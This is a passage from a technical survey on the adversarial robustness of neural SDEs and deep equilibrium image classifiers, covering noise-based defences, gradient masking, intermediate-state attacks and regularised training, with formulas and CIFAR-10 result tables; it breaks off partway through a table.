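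where $\omega_j$ is the $j$-th noise draw. Suppose the noise in one pixel's gradient is Gaussian and ten times as large as the gradient's true value. A single draw then gives the right sign 54% of the time, 20 draws give it 67% of the time and 100 draws 84%.

An attack on a random defence can use many small steps instead of many draws per step, because the errors from single draws cancel over time. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, used one draw per step to attack five random defences that earlier attacks had broken with EOT. With enough iterations and suitable step sizes, they succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images. For one defence, the original attack had used 100 steps with 1,000 draws each, and 40,000 single-draw steps succeeded on 98.4% of images. An attack without EOT is therefore not necessarily weak. Its strength depends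 on the total number of gradients and on a step size small enough for the errors to cancel, and the neural SDE paper reports neither the number of gradients nor the step size.

A handful of draws can also be too few. *DRIFT* (2025) tested its own random defence with 5, 10 and 20 draws per step. Going from 5 to 20 draws lowered robust accuracy by 5.82 points at radius 1/255 and by about 19 points at radii from 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, going from 10 to 20 draws still lowered it by 6.34 points, so the attack had not levelled off, which is sign 4 with noise draws in place of iterations.

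Randomness can also make a defence look weaker than it is. A network that misclassifies an image in one run out of twenty will eventually do so during a long attack, even if the attack has had no effect. *Stochastic Security* (2020) points out that the averaged prediction is an ordinary deterministic classifier, and that a fair test has to attack that classifier and average over enough runs before counting the attack as successful. About 150 runs gave a stable answer for the defence in that paper.

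The closest thing to a retest of the neural SDE is an attack on its forerunner, a network with a layer of Gaussian noise before every convolution. Two of the neural SDE's inventors had helped design this earlier network, which Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) call RobustNet and attack on CIFAR-10 in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*. EOT with ten draws lowered its accuracy by about 10% compared with standard PGD, and more draws had little further effect. Dziedzic and Krishnan concluded that the noise hides gradients to some extent but that EOT alone doesn't defeat the network.

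They also ran the label-only Boundary Attack, and it failed. Its failure is weak evidence against masking here, unlike on a deterministic network, because the attack follows a decision boundary that moves at every query. Only about 20% of the adversarial images it found at the start were still adversarial when the main search began. A query-only attack on a random network therefore has to repeat and average its queries before the comparison behind sign 2 is informative.

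### Noise during training

Adding noise only during classification doesn't protect a network. Dziedzic and Krishnan added noise or compression to the inputs of a network trained without either. On CIFAR-10, accuracy recovered from 0% to about 85% if the attacker didn't know about the defence, but an attacker with unlimited adaptive steps reduced it to 0% again. Adding noise to the weights with a standard deviation of 0.01 brought no robustness, and 0.02 reduced the network to guessing unless it had been trained with the noise. After such training, the network tolerated 0.07 and gained some robustness, but its clean accuracy fell.

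One can isolate the benefit of training with noise by switching the noise off afterwards and comparing the result with a network trained without it. *Train Stochastic Non Linear Coupled ODEs to Classify and Generate* (2025) does this for a classifier whose state settles near one of several planted attractors, one per class. The classifier reads the late-time average of the trajectory, so the random version performs exactly like its noise-free counterpart with the same weights. The weights trained with noise withstood corrupted MNIST images better than those trained without it. A related study, *Deterministic versus stochastic dynamical classifiers* (2024), also found more resistance to random perturbations after training with multiplicative noise, while MNIST accuracy stayed between 97.2% and 98.0% at all noise levels. Both papers call their tests "adversarial", but the tests used random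 perturbations, with no search for the worst one.

*Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks* provides some theory for this effect, deriving an approximate formula for what small noise adds to the training loss of a recurrent network. Under the paper's assumptions, the extra term favours flatter minima, more stable dynamics and larger classification margins. Larger margins would help against attacks, but the formula holds only for small noise, and stabilisation in the sense of the corollary needs large noise.

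Regularisation also improves accuracy on clean images, which hiding gradients cannot do. Oganesyan et al. (2020), in *Stochasticity in Neural ODEs*, found that neural SDEs can outperform their deterministic versions on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. In the neural SDE paper's table, noise in training accounts for two of the three points of accuracy gained on clean CIFAR-10 images.

### The Feynman–Kac ensemble

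Wang, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *ResNets Ensemble via the Feynman-Kac Formalism to Improve Natural and Robust Accuracies*, built their defence around smoothing. They treat a ResNet as the Euler solution of a differential equation with velocity $F$. Let $u(x,t)$ be the class score that a state $x$ at time $t$ will eventually receive. Without noise, $u$ is constant along each trajectory, and it can change abruptly from one trajectory to the next. Wang and colleagues add a diffusion term that evens out these changes:

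$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+F\cdot\nabla u+\tfrac12\sigma^2\Delta u=0,\qquad u(x,1)=\text{classifier}(x)$$

The Laplace operator $\Delta$ is the sum of second derivatives, the same one that describes how heat spreads. Solving this equation on a grid is impossible in thousands of dimensions, but the Feynman–Kac formula expresses its solution as an average over random trajectories:

$$u(x,0)=\mathbb E\big[\text{classifier}(x(1))\;\big|\;x(0)=x\big],\qquad dx=F\,dt+\sigma\,dB$$

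So the smoothed score is what a noisy ResNet outputs on average. Smoothing can remove errors in thin pockets. If a strip of width 0.02 inside the cat region carries the label "dog", noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lands in the strip at most 8% of the time, and the averaged prediction is "cat" throughout. Smoothing does not move a straight boundary between large regions, however. An image 0.1 from such a boundary is still 0.1 from it afterwards, and only the score changes more gently. (Randomised smoothing, covered with the other certificates, turns this kind of averaging into a guaranteed radius.)

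In a one-dimensional model, Gao and colleagues prove that a majority vote over enough noise draws returns exactly the undefended classifier. A single noisy prediction looks more robust in their model if one counts only inputs classified correctly before the attack. For a perturbation of 0.5 and noise of standard deviation 1, their formulas imply that 83.9% of those inputs are still classified correctly under attack, compared with 82.2% without the defence. But the defence lowers clean accuracy from 84.1% to 76.0%, and accuracy under attack over all inputs from 69.1% to 63.8%.

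Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the slope of $u$ that contains the factor $e^{\gamma-\sigma^2}$, where $\gamma$ depends on how strongly $F$ stretches space. Their proof requires $\sigma^2 \le \gamma$, so the factor never falls below 1. At $\sigma=0.1$, the value they used in adversarial training, the noise lowers the bound by 1%.

For the experiments, they added Gaussian noise after every residual block and averaged one or more such networks, trained jointly with PGD-AT at 8/255. The attack was iterated FGSM (another name for BIM), with 20 steps of 2/255 and gradients averaged over five noise draws. These are their CIFAR-10 results:

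| Network | Noise | Clean | FGSM | Iterated FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | no | 75.11% | 50.89% | 46.03% |
| Two ResNet20s | no | 75.75% | 51.11% | 47.28% |
| ResNet44 | no | 78.89% | 54.54% | 48.85% |
| ResNet20 | yes | 77.21% | 55.35% | 49.06% |
| Two ResNet20s | yes | 80.34% | 57.23% | 50.06% |
| Five ResNet20s | yes | 82.52% | 58.92% | 51.48% |
| ResNet44 | yes | 82.03% | 57.80% | 51.83% |

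Noise raises accuracy under the iterated attack by about three points, whether the model is one ResNet20, two ResNet20s or a ResNet44. A single noisy network does no averaging when it classifies an image, so smoothing cannot explain its gain. Averaging five networks instead of one adds another 2.4 points but takes five times the parameters, and one noisy ResNet44 does slightly better than the five-network ensemble with half its parameters. The Feynman–Kac formula averages over many noise draws through the same weights, but the ensemble averages different networks with one draw each, so the experiments never tested the smoothing that the theory describes.

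That leaves regularisation and hidden gradients. To check for hidden gradients, Wang and colleagues attacked noisy ensembles trained only on clean images, and the ensembles' accuracy fell to between 0% and 0.03%. This is good evidence that the noise doesn't stop the attack on those networks. It also counts against noise as a defence on its own, because a ResNet with Gaussian noise after every block is in effect a neural SDE with additive noise, and it kept almost no accuracy at 8/255.

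The check does not fully settle the three points. Adversarial training usually makes gradients smaller, so the same noise can obscure them more, and *DRIFT* shows how much five draws can miss. Noise may also weaken the attack used during training, which would raise clean accuracy much as training at a smaller radius does. Rerunning the attack on the single noisy ResNet20 with 20 and then 100 draws would show how much of the gain remains.

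Dziedzic and Krishnan did find a benefit in a similar combination. RobustNet with adversarial training beat adversarial training alone under CW and PGD attacks that used EOT. Noise seems able to add a little robustness, but most of it still comes from adversarial training. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) makes a similar distinction for defences such as DiffPure and recommends measuring the robustness due to randomness separately from that due to purification.

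### Uncertainty as a warning sign

A network with random dynamics can give different outputs each time it runs on the same image, and a large spread could reveal an attack even when the predicted label is wrong. *SDE-Net* (2020) tested this with a neural SDE built to estimate uncertainty and trained without adversarial examples. It measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random attacked image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random clean one, where 50% is chance. On SVHN under FGSM, AUROC approached 100% at a perturbation size of one, compared with about 90% for the other methods. Under PGD, it was still above 80% after 100 iterations.

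Very large perturbations should be easy to detect, so the PGD result is more relevant. But FGSM and PGD are normally used only to change the label. An attacker who knows about the detector would also try to lower the uncertainty score, using gradients averaged over the noise. *SDE-Net* calls for further work on strong attackers.

Bayesian neural networks, which treat the weights as random and average over them, have raised similar hopes of robustness. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) used relatively simple attacks to break both the averaged predictions of such networks and detectors based on their uncertainty. The attacks worked even when the networks used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a compute-intensive method for sampling the weights. Feng and colleagues also traced earlier claims of inherent robustness to conceptual and experimental errors. Their networks were not neural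 SDEs, but the result removes one reason to expect that random weights or states are enough to protect a classifier.

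## Attacks on deep equilibrium models through their intermediate states

A DEQ adds no noise, so an attacker doesn't have to average gradients over random draws. But the standard gradient assumes that the solver has reached the fixed point, and the solver often stops earlier. Yang and colleagues adversarially trained a DEQ that kept 80% accuracy under PGD with this gradient but only 6% under a query-only attack. They then built attacks that use the solver's intermediate states. From these tests they concluded that a properly trained DEQ is about as robust as an ordinary network of the same size. The new attacks exposed a good deal of gradient masking, but the conclusion depends on a defence that the attacks were not designed to break.

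### The implicit gradient

Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, derived the gradient from the fixed-point equation alone. If the input $x$ changes slightly, the fixed point moves, and $z^*=f(z^*;x)$ must still hold at its new position. Differentiating both sides gives

$$\frac{dz^*}{dx}=J\,\frac{dz^*}{dx}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial x},\qquad\text{hence}\qquad \frac{dz^*}{dx}=(I-J)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$$

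where $J$ is the Jacobian of $f$ with respect to $z$ at the fixed point. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is then

$$\nabla_x L=\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top}u,\qquad u=J^\top u+\frac{\partial L}{\partial z^*}$$

$J$ can have more than a million rows, so inverting $I-J$ directly is infeasible. The equation for $u$ avoids the inversion because it is another fixed-point equation, this one linear, and a second run of the solver finds $u$.

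This backward solve uses only the layer and $z^*$, not the steps that led to $z^*$. Bai and colleagues mention that one could instead store those steps and backpropagate through them.

The implicit gradient is very accurate if the solver converges. In *On Training Implicit Models*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) checked this on a small layer with a Lipschitz constant of 0.9. They applied the layer 100 times, until the relative error was below $10^{-5}$, and compared the implicit gradient with the gradient from backpropagation through all the iterations. The cosine similarity was above 0.9999.

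### When the solver stops early

Large DEQs rarely converge that well. In *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization*, Bai, Koltun and Kolter (2021) report that the fixed point becomes harder to find as training goes on, so practitioners cap the number of iterations. They warn that a capped solver may stop far from the fixed point and can produce very noisy gradients. On CIFAR-10, one of their earlier DEQs reached 93.6% accuracy with 17 evaluations of the layer, but 89.1% when stopped after six.

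Take $f(z;x)=0.9z+x$. The fixed point is $10x$, so the implicit gradient is 10. Applying the layer eight times from zero gives

$$z_8=(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots+0.9^7)\,x\approx5.7x$$

and the output that the classifier actually reads has slope 5.7. The error does no harm here, since PGD uses only the sign of the gradient.

With two coordinates the sign itself can be wrong. Suppose one pixel $x$ feeds both coordinates of

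$$f_1=0.9z_1+x,\qquad f_2=0.5z_2+4x$$

and the loss is $z_1-z_2$. The fixed point is $(10x,\,8x)$, so the implicit gradient is $10-8=2$, and PGD makes the pixel brighter. After eight iterations the slow first coordinate has covered 57% of the distance to its fixed point, while the second has almost arrived. The computed loss therefore has slope $5.7-8.0=-2.3$, and brightening the pixel lowers it. PGD moves this pixel the wrong way at every step, and running it for longer doesn't help.

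Broyden's method would solve this linear example in a few steps, but eight steps may not be enough for a nonlinear layer with thousands of features. A nonlinear layer adds a second error, because the software evaluates $J$ at the state where the solver stopped instead of at the fixed point. *Efficient and Modular Implicit Differentiation* (Blondel, Berthet and colleagues, 2021) proves bounds on the error of the implicit formula at an approximate solution. These bounds measure error against the derivative of the true fixed point, but an attacker needs the derivative of the state that the solver returned.

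### Unrolled gradients

Geng and colleagues proposed a cheaper gradient for training. Starting from the solver's output, they run $k$ further damped steps,

$$\hat z_{t+1}=(1-\lambda)\,\hat z_t+\lambda f(\hat z_t;x)$$

and backpropagate through those steps only, treating the starting state as a constant. The damping factor $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and leaves the fixed point where it was. If the layer is a contraction, the unrolled gradient approaches the implicit one as $k$ grows. Typical settings are $k=5$ and $\lambda=0.5$.

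The unrolled gradient has an advantage when the solver has not converged. As Geng and colleagues point out, it is the exact gradient of the last $k$ steps. The implicit gradient is not the exact gradient of any computation unless the forward and backward solves are both free of numerical error.

But unrolling the last $k$ steps differentiates only part of the network. In the two-coordinate example, unrolling five damped steps gives a slope of $-3.8$. If the solver stops after eight iterations, the true slope is $-2.3$, so the unrolled gradient has the right sign. After 50 iterations the true slope is $+1.9$, and the unrolled gradient is now the one with the wrong sign. A careful tester therefore has to try both gradients.

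McCallum, Arora and Foster (2025), in *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models*, describe a newer DEQ that removes the choice because its gradient can be computed exactly. It also needs far fewer layer evaluations than earlier DEQs. They developed it to make training more stable, but an attacker could use the exact gradient too.

### A DEQ that never reached its fixed point

Yang and colleagues trained their DEQs on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT at radius 8/255, using ten steps of size 2/255. DEQ-Large has 10 million parameters, about as many as a ResNet-18, and DEQ-XL has 48 million, about as many as a WideResNet-34-10. Both use Broyden's method, by default with 8 forward and 7 backward iterations. The table shows different versions of DEQ-Large.

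| Gradient used in training | Iterations, forward/backward | Clean | PGD-10, implicit gradient | PGD-10, unrolled gradient | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit | 8/7 | 78.24% | 79.97% | 37.07% | 5.95% |
| Implicit | 18/20 | 73.16% | 39.92% | 40.00% | 47.20% |
| Implicit | 30/30 | 81.17% | 41.51% | 37.12% | not reported |
| Implicit | 50/50 | 73.51% | 37.29% | 36.70% | not reported |
| Unrolled | 8/7 | 78.03% | 48.03% | 42.67% | 45.34% |

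The network in the top row was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. Either the implicit gradient tended to point the wrong way, or training had adapted the network to exactly this kind of perturbation. The Square attack lowered its accuracy to 5.95%. This is the most extreme case of sign 2 in this field.

Running the attack for longer would not have exposed the problem. With 1,000 steps, accuracy was 80.10% with implicit gradients and 36.39% with unrolled ones, so both attacks had levelled off (sign 4 was absent). The attack with unrolled gradients still missed adversarial examples for about 30% of the test images.

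Yang and colleagues traced the failure to the forward solver. They measured the relative error $\|f(z_n;x)-z_n\|/\|f(z_n;x)\|$, which is zero at a fixed point. For this network, the error stayed above 0.75 at every iteration, so the output was far from an equilibrium. The error fell to 0.04 for the network trained with unrolled gradients.

Adversarial training may itself have caused the failure to converge. A network can lower its training loss either by resisting the perturbations or by making the attack that creates them fail, and a DEQ that doesn't converge makes the attack fail. Checkpoint selection also favoured gradient masking. Yang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD-10, computed with the same gradient as in training, and a network for which this gradient is misleading scores very well on that measure.

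More forward iterations largely solved this problem. With 18 forward and 20 backward iterations, attacks using the two gradients gave almost the same accuracy, and Square was weaker than PGD, as expected. On the network trained with unrolled gradients, raising only the backward iterations from 7 to 20 lowered accuracy by just about one point, and the unrolled gradient remained the stronger attack. That network also runs the unrolled steps as part of its forward computation, so the unrolled gradient matches its output better.

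### States that the standard attack ignores

A second kind of masking remains even if the solver converges. All the states $z_1,z_2,\dots$ have the same shape as the final one, so the classifier can take any of them as input. The implicit and unrolled gradients both start from the final state, and neither follows the path the solver took to reach it. Attacks that use these gradients therefore target the final state, and Yang and colleagues found that classifying from earlier states was more robust to them in every network they trained adversarially.

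The effect was largest in the network with 50 forward and 50 backward iterations. Under PGD-10 with unrolled gradients from the final state, accuracy was 36.70% at the output and 73.93% at the best earlier state. Yang and colleagues attribute this gap to misaligned gradients and compare it to the masking that Huang and colleagues found in neural ODEs with adaptive steps.

Stopping early on purpose does not make the label safer in the example $f=0.9z+x$. The perturbed input enters at every iteration, so fewer iterations leave less time for its effect to build up. Raising $x$ by 0.1 moves the fixed point by 1 but moves $z_8$ by only 0.57. However, the state itself is smaller by the same factor, so the margin shrinks along with the perturbation, as it does with uniform contraction.

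### Two ways to attack an intermediate state

The first method, the simultaneous adjoint, runs the backward solve alongside the forward one. Write $g(z)=f(z;x)-z$, which is zero at the fixed point. Broyden's method updates the state with

$$z_{n+1}=z_n-\alpha B_n\,g(z_n)$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and $B_n$ is a running estimate of the inverse Jacobian of $g$. The attack reuses this estimate to update $u$ at the same time:

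$$v_n=J(z_n)^\top u_n+\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}(z_n)-u_n,\qquad u_{n+1}=u_n-\beta B_n^\top v_n$$

Here $v_n$ is the error in the backward equation at $u_n$, with the current state in place of the fixed point. Multiplying $u_n$ by the layer's derivative with respect to the input gives a gradient for each iteration. Yang and colleagues checked that these gradients follow the forward solve and found that the attack using $u_{n+1}$, which depends directly on $z_n$, always damaged $z_n$ most. They also tuned the step size $\beta$ to make the attack as strong as possible.

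The second method starts the damped steps of Geng and colleagues from an intermediate state $z_n$ instead of the final one, and backpropagates through them. It is simpler, a little faster and usually stronger. The best starting state can differ from the one under attack. Against $z_3$ in DEQ-Large, the strongest attack unrolled $z_1$ by a single step. Yang and colleagues suggest that a perturbation computed at $z_1$ needs a few iterations to take full effect.

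Either method can also average its gradients over all the iterations, which gives an ensemble attack on the whole path.

DEQ-Large, trained only on clean images, reached 92.53% clean accuracy, but ordinary PGD-10 reduced the accuracy of every state from $z_2$ onwards to 0.00%. The first state kept 2.00% accuracy under PGD-10 and 1.31% under a stronger attack, but it classified only 38.81% of clean images correctly. The fixed point therefore did not protect the model at this radius, although it is supposed to act as an attractor that pulls perturbed states back.

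The simultaneous adjoint was weaker than the unrolled gradient even on this easy target. PGD using the adjoint's gradient from the final state left 8.90% accuracy at the output, compared with 0.00% using the unrolled gradient.

### Early exit and averaging as defences

Yang and colleagues also used the intermediate states for defence. The early-exit defence classifies one chosen state, and the averaging defence classifies the mean of all the states. Neither needs extra memory, because the solver can keep a running sum.

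The table gives the accuracy of each defence under the strongest attack of each type. All the networks in it were trained with unrolled gradients and 8 forward iterations.

| Network and defence | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEQ-Large, final state | 78.03% | 42.67% | 37.27% |
| DEQ-Large, early exit | 79.57% | 29.38% | 25.41% |
| DEQ-Large, averaging | 79.67% | 47.12% | 48.37% |
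| DEQ-XL, final state | 82.92% | 48.58% | 43.97% |
| DEQ-XL, early exit | 80.12% | 48.88% | 56.58% |
| DEQ-XL, averaging | 81.17% | 51.70% | 54.09% |

For DEQ-Large, early exit is worse than no defence. Under an attack that uses unrolled gradients from the final state, early exit has 51.90% accuracy, nine points more than the final state, but its accuracy falls to 29.38% when the attack targets the intermediate states. In the network with 50 iterations, it falls from about 75% to 12.44%.

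Yang and colleagues chose the exit state in a way that makes this outcome likely. They picked the state with the highest accuracy under ordinary PGD-10 on separate validation images. That attack targets the final state, so the rule favors states that the attack fails to disrupt.

Averaging does better than early exit, but its test was easier. Yang and colleagues searched many intermediate gradients for the one that did most damage to early exit, then used the same gradient against averaging without searching for the one that would do most damage there. Their ensemble attack comes closer to targeting the average directly, but it averages the gradients of separate losses, one per state. The defence computes a single loss from the averaged state, and the gradient of that loss is generally different.

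### The claim of parity with ordinary networks

Yang and colleagues compared the averaging defence with published results for a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-34-10 trained with PGD-AT. They describe the DEQs as competitive with these networks or slightly more robust.

| Network | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% | 48.51% |
| DEQ-Large, averaging | 79.67% | 47.12% | 48.37% | 47.12% |
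| WideResNet-34-10 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% | 52.19% |
| DEQ-XL, averaging | 81.17% | 51.70% | 54.09% | 51.70% |

DEQ-XL is ahead only under AutoAttack. This comparison is misleading because AutoAttack, normally the stronger attack, is weaker than ten steps of PGD on the averaged DEQs. The fair comparison uses the lowest accuracy that any attack reached, and by that measure DEQ-Large trails by 1.39 points and DEQ-XL by 0.49. On clean images, they trail by about three and five points, respectively.

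Even these small gaps probably make the DEQs look more robust than they are. Yang and colleagues attribute the weak AutoAttack results to the attack overfitting to the gradients of one state, which makes it less effective against a defence that uses another. Their figures support this. AutoAttack includes Square, so a full run against a given output can't leave accuracy higher than Square alone does. Square left 45.34% accuracy at the final state of DEQ-Large, but AutoAttack with gradients from other states left up to 65.53%. Plausibly, they ran AutoAttack against one state and then scored the same images on another.

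If so, the test has the same flaw that Croce and colleagues found in the evaluation of SODEF. Images that AutoAttack made to fool one output are a poor test of a different output.

When the strongest attack and the defence both use the final state, AutoAttack leaves about five points less accuracy than PGD-10 on both DEQs, much as it does on the two ordinary networks. If a well-aimed AutoAttack had the same advantage against the averaging defence, accuracy would be roughly 42% for DEQ-Large and 47% for DEQ-XL, though this is an extrapolation. Without averaging, the measured accuracies at the final state are 37.27% and 43.97%, which are 11 and 8 points below those of the ordinary networks.

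The same three researchers and one more colleague later tested DEQ-Large more thoroughly (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023). *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations* describes the earlier DEQs as still less robust than ordinary networks. The researchers retrained the PGD-AT version and classified inputs from its second-to-last state. Their attacks covered all 144 combinations of eight starting states, one to nine unrolled steps and two damping factors.

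The strongest PGD attack left 49.45% accuracy and AutoAttack left 47.58%, so AutoAttack was again the stronger of the two. The follow-up credits this to the wider search, which avoids very inaccurate gradients. DEQ-Large still trails the ResNet-18 by about one point. With TRADES in place of PGD-AT, DEQ-Large scored 50.33% under AutoAttack and the ResNet-18 49.14%, but the DEQ's clean accuracy was 6.5 points lower. (The follow-up's new training methods, which raise these scores, belong to the next section.)

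The damping factor $\lambda$ matters more than the original study suggested. On the follow-up's most robust network, the strongest attack with $\lambda=1$ reduced accuracy to 59.14%, and the strongest with $\lambda=0.5$ reduced it to 55.18%. The original study's strongest attack on early exit in DEQ-Large used $\lambda=1$.

The follow-up reports accuracy under the single most damaging of the 144 attacks. Counting an image as robust only if all 144 attacks failed on it would give a stricter figure without running any new attacks. Accuracy could only be lower by this measure, because different attacks fool different images.

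The ordinary networks had the advantage of weight decay, which is known to matter a great deal in adversarial training. When Yang and colleagues tried it on a DEQ in the follow-up, the training loss became undefined after about 20 epochs. Part of the remaining gap may therefore come from the training rather than the architecture.

An exact attack on the averaging defence would be more informative than further approximate attacks. Eight Broyden steps are differentiable, so an attacker can store them all, average the states as the defence does, and backpropagate from the single resulting loss. Memory should not be an obstacle, because the usual pretraining for one small CIFAR-10 model that Geng and colleagues studied already backpropagates through ten unrolled layers. Yang and colleagues note that an attacker need not respect the DEQ's memory limit, but neither of their studies reports this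 attack.

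## Adversarial training and regularised iterations for deep equilibrium models

Adversarial training can leave a DEQ with a solver that no longer reaches a fixed point. This happened to the network that kept 80% accuracy under PGD but 6% under Square. Anyone training a robust DEQ therefore has to control the iteration as well as the output. Researchers have tried a penalty on the layer's Jacobian, training on intermediate states, updates to the image during classification, and a Lyapunov constraint. The best AutoAttack accuracy among these methods is 51.50% at 8/255, about two points above a ResNet-18 of similar size. That lead depends on image updates that the attacks did not differentiate through.

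### How adversarial training affects convergence

Near a fixed point, each application of the layer multiplies a small error by the Jacobian $J$. The error shrinks to zero if the spectral radius of $J$, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. Bai and colleagues found that even after ordinary training, a DEQ can need more than three times as many iterations as it did at the start.

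Adversarial training can make the problem much worse. Yang and colleagues tracked the spectral radius of a DEQ-Large trained with implicit gradients and 8 forward iterations. From the 65th checkpoint onwards, it was far above 1, yet the network reached more than 60% accuracy under PGD. With unrolled gradients, the spectral radius stayed around 1 or below.

The unrolled steps probably explain the difference. Training computes the loss after them, so the loss rises if they throw the state off course.

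More solver iterations also restore convergence, but they slow training. With implicit gradients, training processed 28.3 images per second at 8 forward iterations, 22.3 at 18 and 5.3 at 50. With unrolled gradients and 8 iterations, it processed 35.4.

### Jacobian regularisation

Bai and colleagues proposed penalising the Jacobian directly. Computing its eigenvalues would take too long, so they estimate the sum of its squared entries, $\|J\|_F^2$, from a random Gaussian vector $v$:

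$$L_{\text{total}}=L+\gamma\,\frac{\|v^\top J\|^2}{d},\qquad \mathbb E\,\|v^\top J\|^2=\|J\|_F^2\ge\rho(J)^2$$

Here $d$ is the number of features in the state, $\gamma$ is the weight of the penalty and $\rho(J)$ is the spectral radius. One random vector per image is enough in practice. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the penalty cut the number of layer evaluations from 17 to 6 and lowered accuracy from 93.6% to 93.1%. On ImageNet, it cut a small DEQ's evaluations from 27 to 14 and lowered accuracy from 75.4% to 74.5%. Bai and colleagues warn that the penalty reduces the growing instability but does not eliminate it.

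Yang and colleagues raised $\gamma$ from 0.4 to 3.2 while adversarially training a DEQ with implicit gradients and 8 iterations. The solver's relative error stayed above 0.6 at every setting, and the Square attack still reduced accuracy far more than PGD did.

One possible reason is that the penalty averages over all directions, while a single direction can prevent convergence. In a state with 10,000 features, a Jacobian equal to half the identity matrix adds 0.25 to the penalty, even though the iteration converges quickly. A Jacobian with one eigenvalue of 3 and zeros elsewhere adds only 0.0009, but the iteration diverges.

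The penalty was more useful with unrolled gradients. In their follow-up study, Yang and colleagues found that PGD-AT was unstable at $\gamma=0.4$ and worked better at $\gamma=2.0$. The choice of $\gamma$ hardly mattered with TRADES, perhaps because TRADES already regularises the network.

Fast convergence does not imply robustness. The layers $0.9z+x$ and $0.5z+5x$ both have the fixed point $10x$, so an attacker who changes $x$ moves both outputs equally far. The second layer converges much faster, but the penalty on $J$ does not limit its larger coefficient on $x$.

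### Solving for the fixed point and the attack together

Adversarial training of a DEQ is expensive because every PGD step needs a forward solve for the state and a backward solve for the gradient. Gurumurthy, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Joint inference and input optimization in equilibrium networks*, merged these loops. Their method updates the state $z$, the gradient vector $u$ and the perturbation $\delta$ together:

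$$\begin{aligned}
z&\leftarrow(1-\alpha_z)\,z+\alpha_z f(z;x+\delta)\\
u&\leftarrow(1-\alpha_u)\,u+\alpha_u\Big(J^\top u+\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\Big)\\
\delta&\leftarrow\Pi\Big(\delta+\alpha_\delta\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top}u\Big)
\end{aligned}$$

The $\alpha$'s are step sizes, and $\Pi$ keeps the perturbation within the allowed radius. The perturbation is updated before the state has converged, so its early steps use an approximate gradient. If all three quantities converge, $z$ is the fixed point for the attacked image and $u$ gives its implicit gradient. The same $u$ gives the gradient for the weights, so training doesn't need another backward solve.

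If each solve takes 15 iterations, 20 PGD steps require 600 forward or backward passes through the layer, while 80 joint iterations require 160. For one MNIST image, 20 PGD steps took 4,360 milliseconds and 80 joint iterations took 1,401, a threefold speed-up.

Gurumurthy and colleagues tested small DEQs on CIFAR-10, limiting the Euclidean size of the attack:

| Training | Radius | Clean | PGD | Joint attack |
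|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 1 | 78.47% | 2.38% | 3.71% |
| PGD | 1 | 54.91% | 37.40% | 36.17% |
| Joint iteration | 1 | 55.54% | 37.31% | 37.77% |
| PGD | 0.5 | 68.48% | 51.77% | 50.14% |
| Joint iteration | 0.5 | 67.79% | 51.39% | 51.25% |

Clean accuracy falls from 78% to 55% at radius 1, but PGD training lowers it just as much, so the joint iteration is not the cause. The radius is twice the usual one for Euclidean attacks, and at 0.5 clean accuracy falls by about 10 points. Small networks and only 20 epochs of training probably made the drop larger.

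The joint attack can also find adversarial examples that PGD misses. On a normally trained MNIST network, accuracy was 80.1% under PGD and 65.9% under the joint attack. But the comparison includes only these two attacks, and both rely on the implicit gradient. Ruling out the masking that Yang and colleagues later found would require a query-only attack.

The joint iteration has its own convergence problems. It often takes 50 to 100 iterations, compared with 10 to 20 for an ordinary DEQ, and Gurumurthy and colleagues warn that stopping early would considerably reduce robustness. To stabilise the longer iteration, they apply the Jacobian penalty at a randomly chosen step instead of the last one.

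### Entropy and random intermediate states

The follow-up by Yang and colleagues extends this idea of regulating the whole path. Standard adversarial training computes its loss only from the final state, but an attack can also exploit earlier states. Yang and colleagues changed both the training and how the network classifies an image.

They first measured how undecided the classifier is at each state $z_t$, using the prediction entropy

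$$H(z_t)=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of class $j$. It is zero when one class has all the probability, and about 2.3 when ten classes share it equally. In an adversarially trained DEQ, the solver converged equally well on clean and attacked images, but attacked images usually gave higher entropy. Averaged over 144 attacks, this was true of more than three-quarters of the images.

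Yang and colleagues link this finding to a theorem that equates the entropy of a dynamical system with the sum of its positive Lyapunov exponents. But the theorem's entropy is different from prediction entropy, which measures the classifier's confidence and can be low even when the prediction is wrong. If the iteration settles at an attracting fixed point, no exponent is positive, so the theorem's entropy is zero however confident the classifier is.

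The first part of the method lowers the entropy during classification. After every two of the solver's eight iterations, it does the following:

1. It holds the state fixed, applies the layer once and computes the prediction entropy.
2. It changes the image by a gradient step that lowers the entropy, and repeats this ten times while keeping the total change within 8/255.
3. It recomputes the latest state from the updated image and lets the solver continue.

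With two classes, a small step that lowers entropy can only raise the probability of the class that is already ahead. If the model gives an attacked cat image 54% dog and 46% cat, the step will raise the probability of dog. The updates are therefore most likely to help if they begin before the attack has put the wrong class ahead.

The second part, used only during training, computes the adversarial loss from a randomly chosen intermediate state, so every state has to classify attacked images correctly. It also speeds up PGD-AT training from 30.2 to 39.9 images per second, because the solver can stop at the chosen state.

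The table gives the results for DEQ-Large on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The PGD column uses the strongest of the 144 intermediate-state attacks.

| Training | Addition | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | none | 77.89% | 49.45% | 47.58% |
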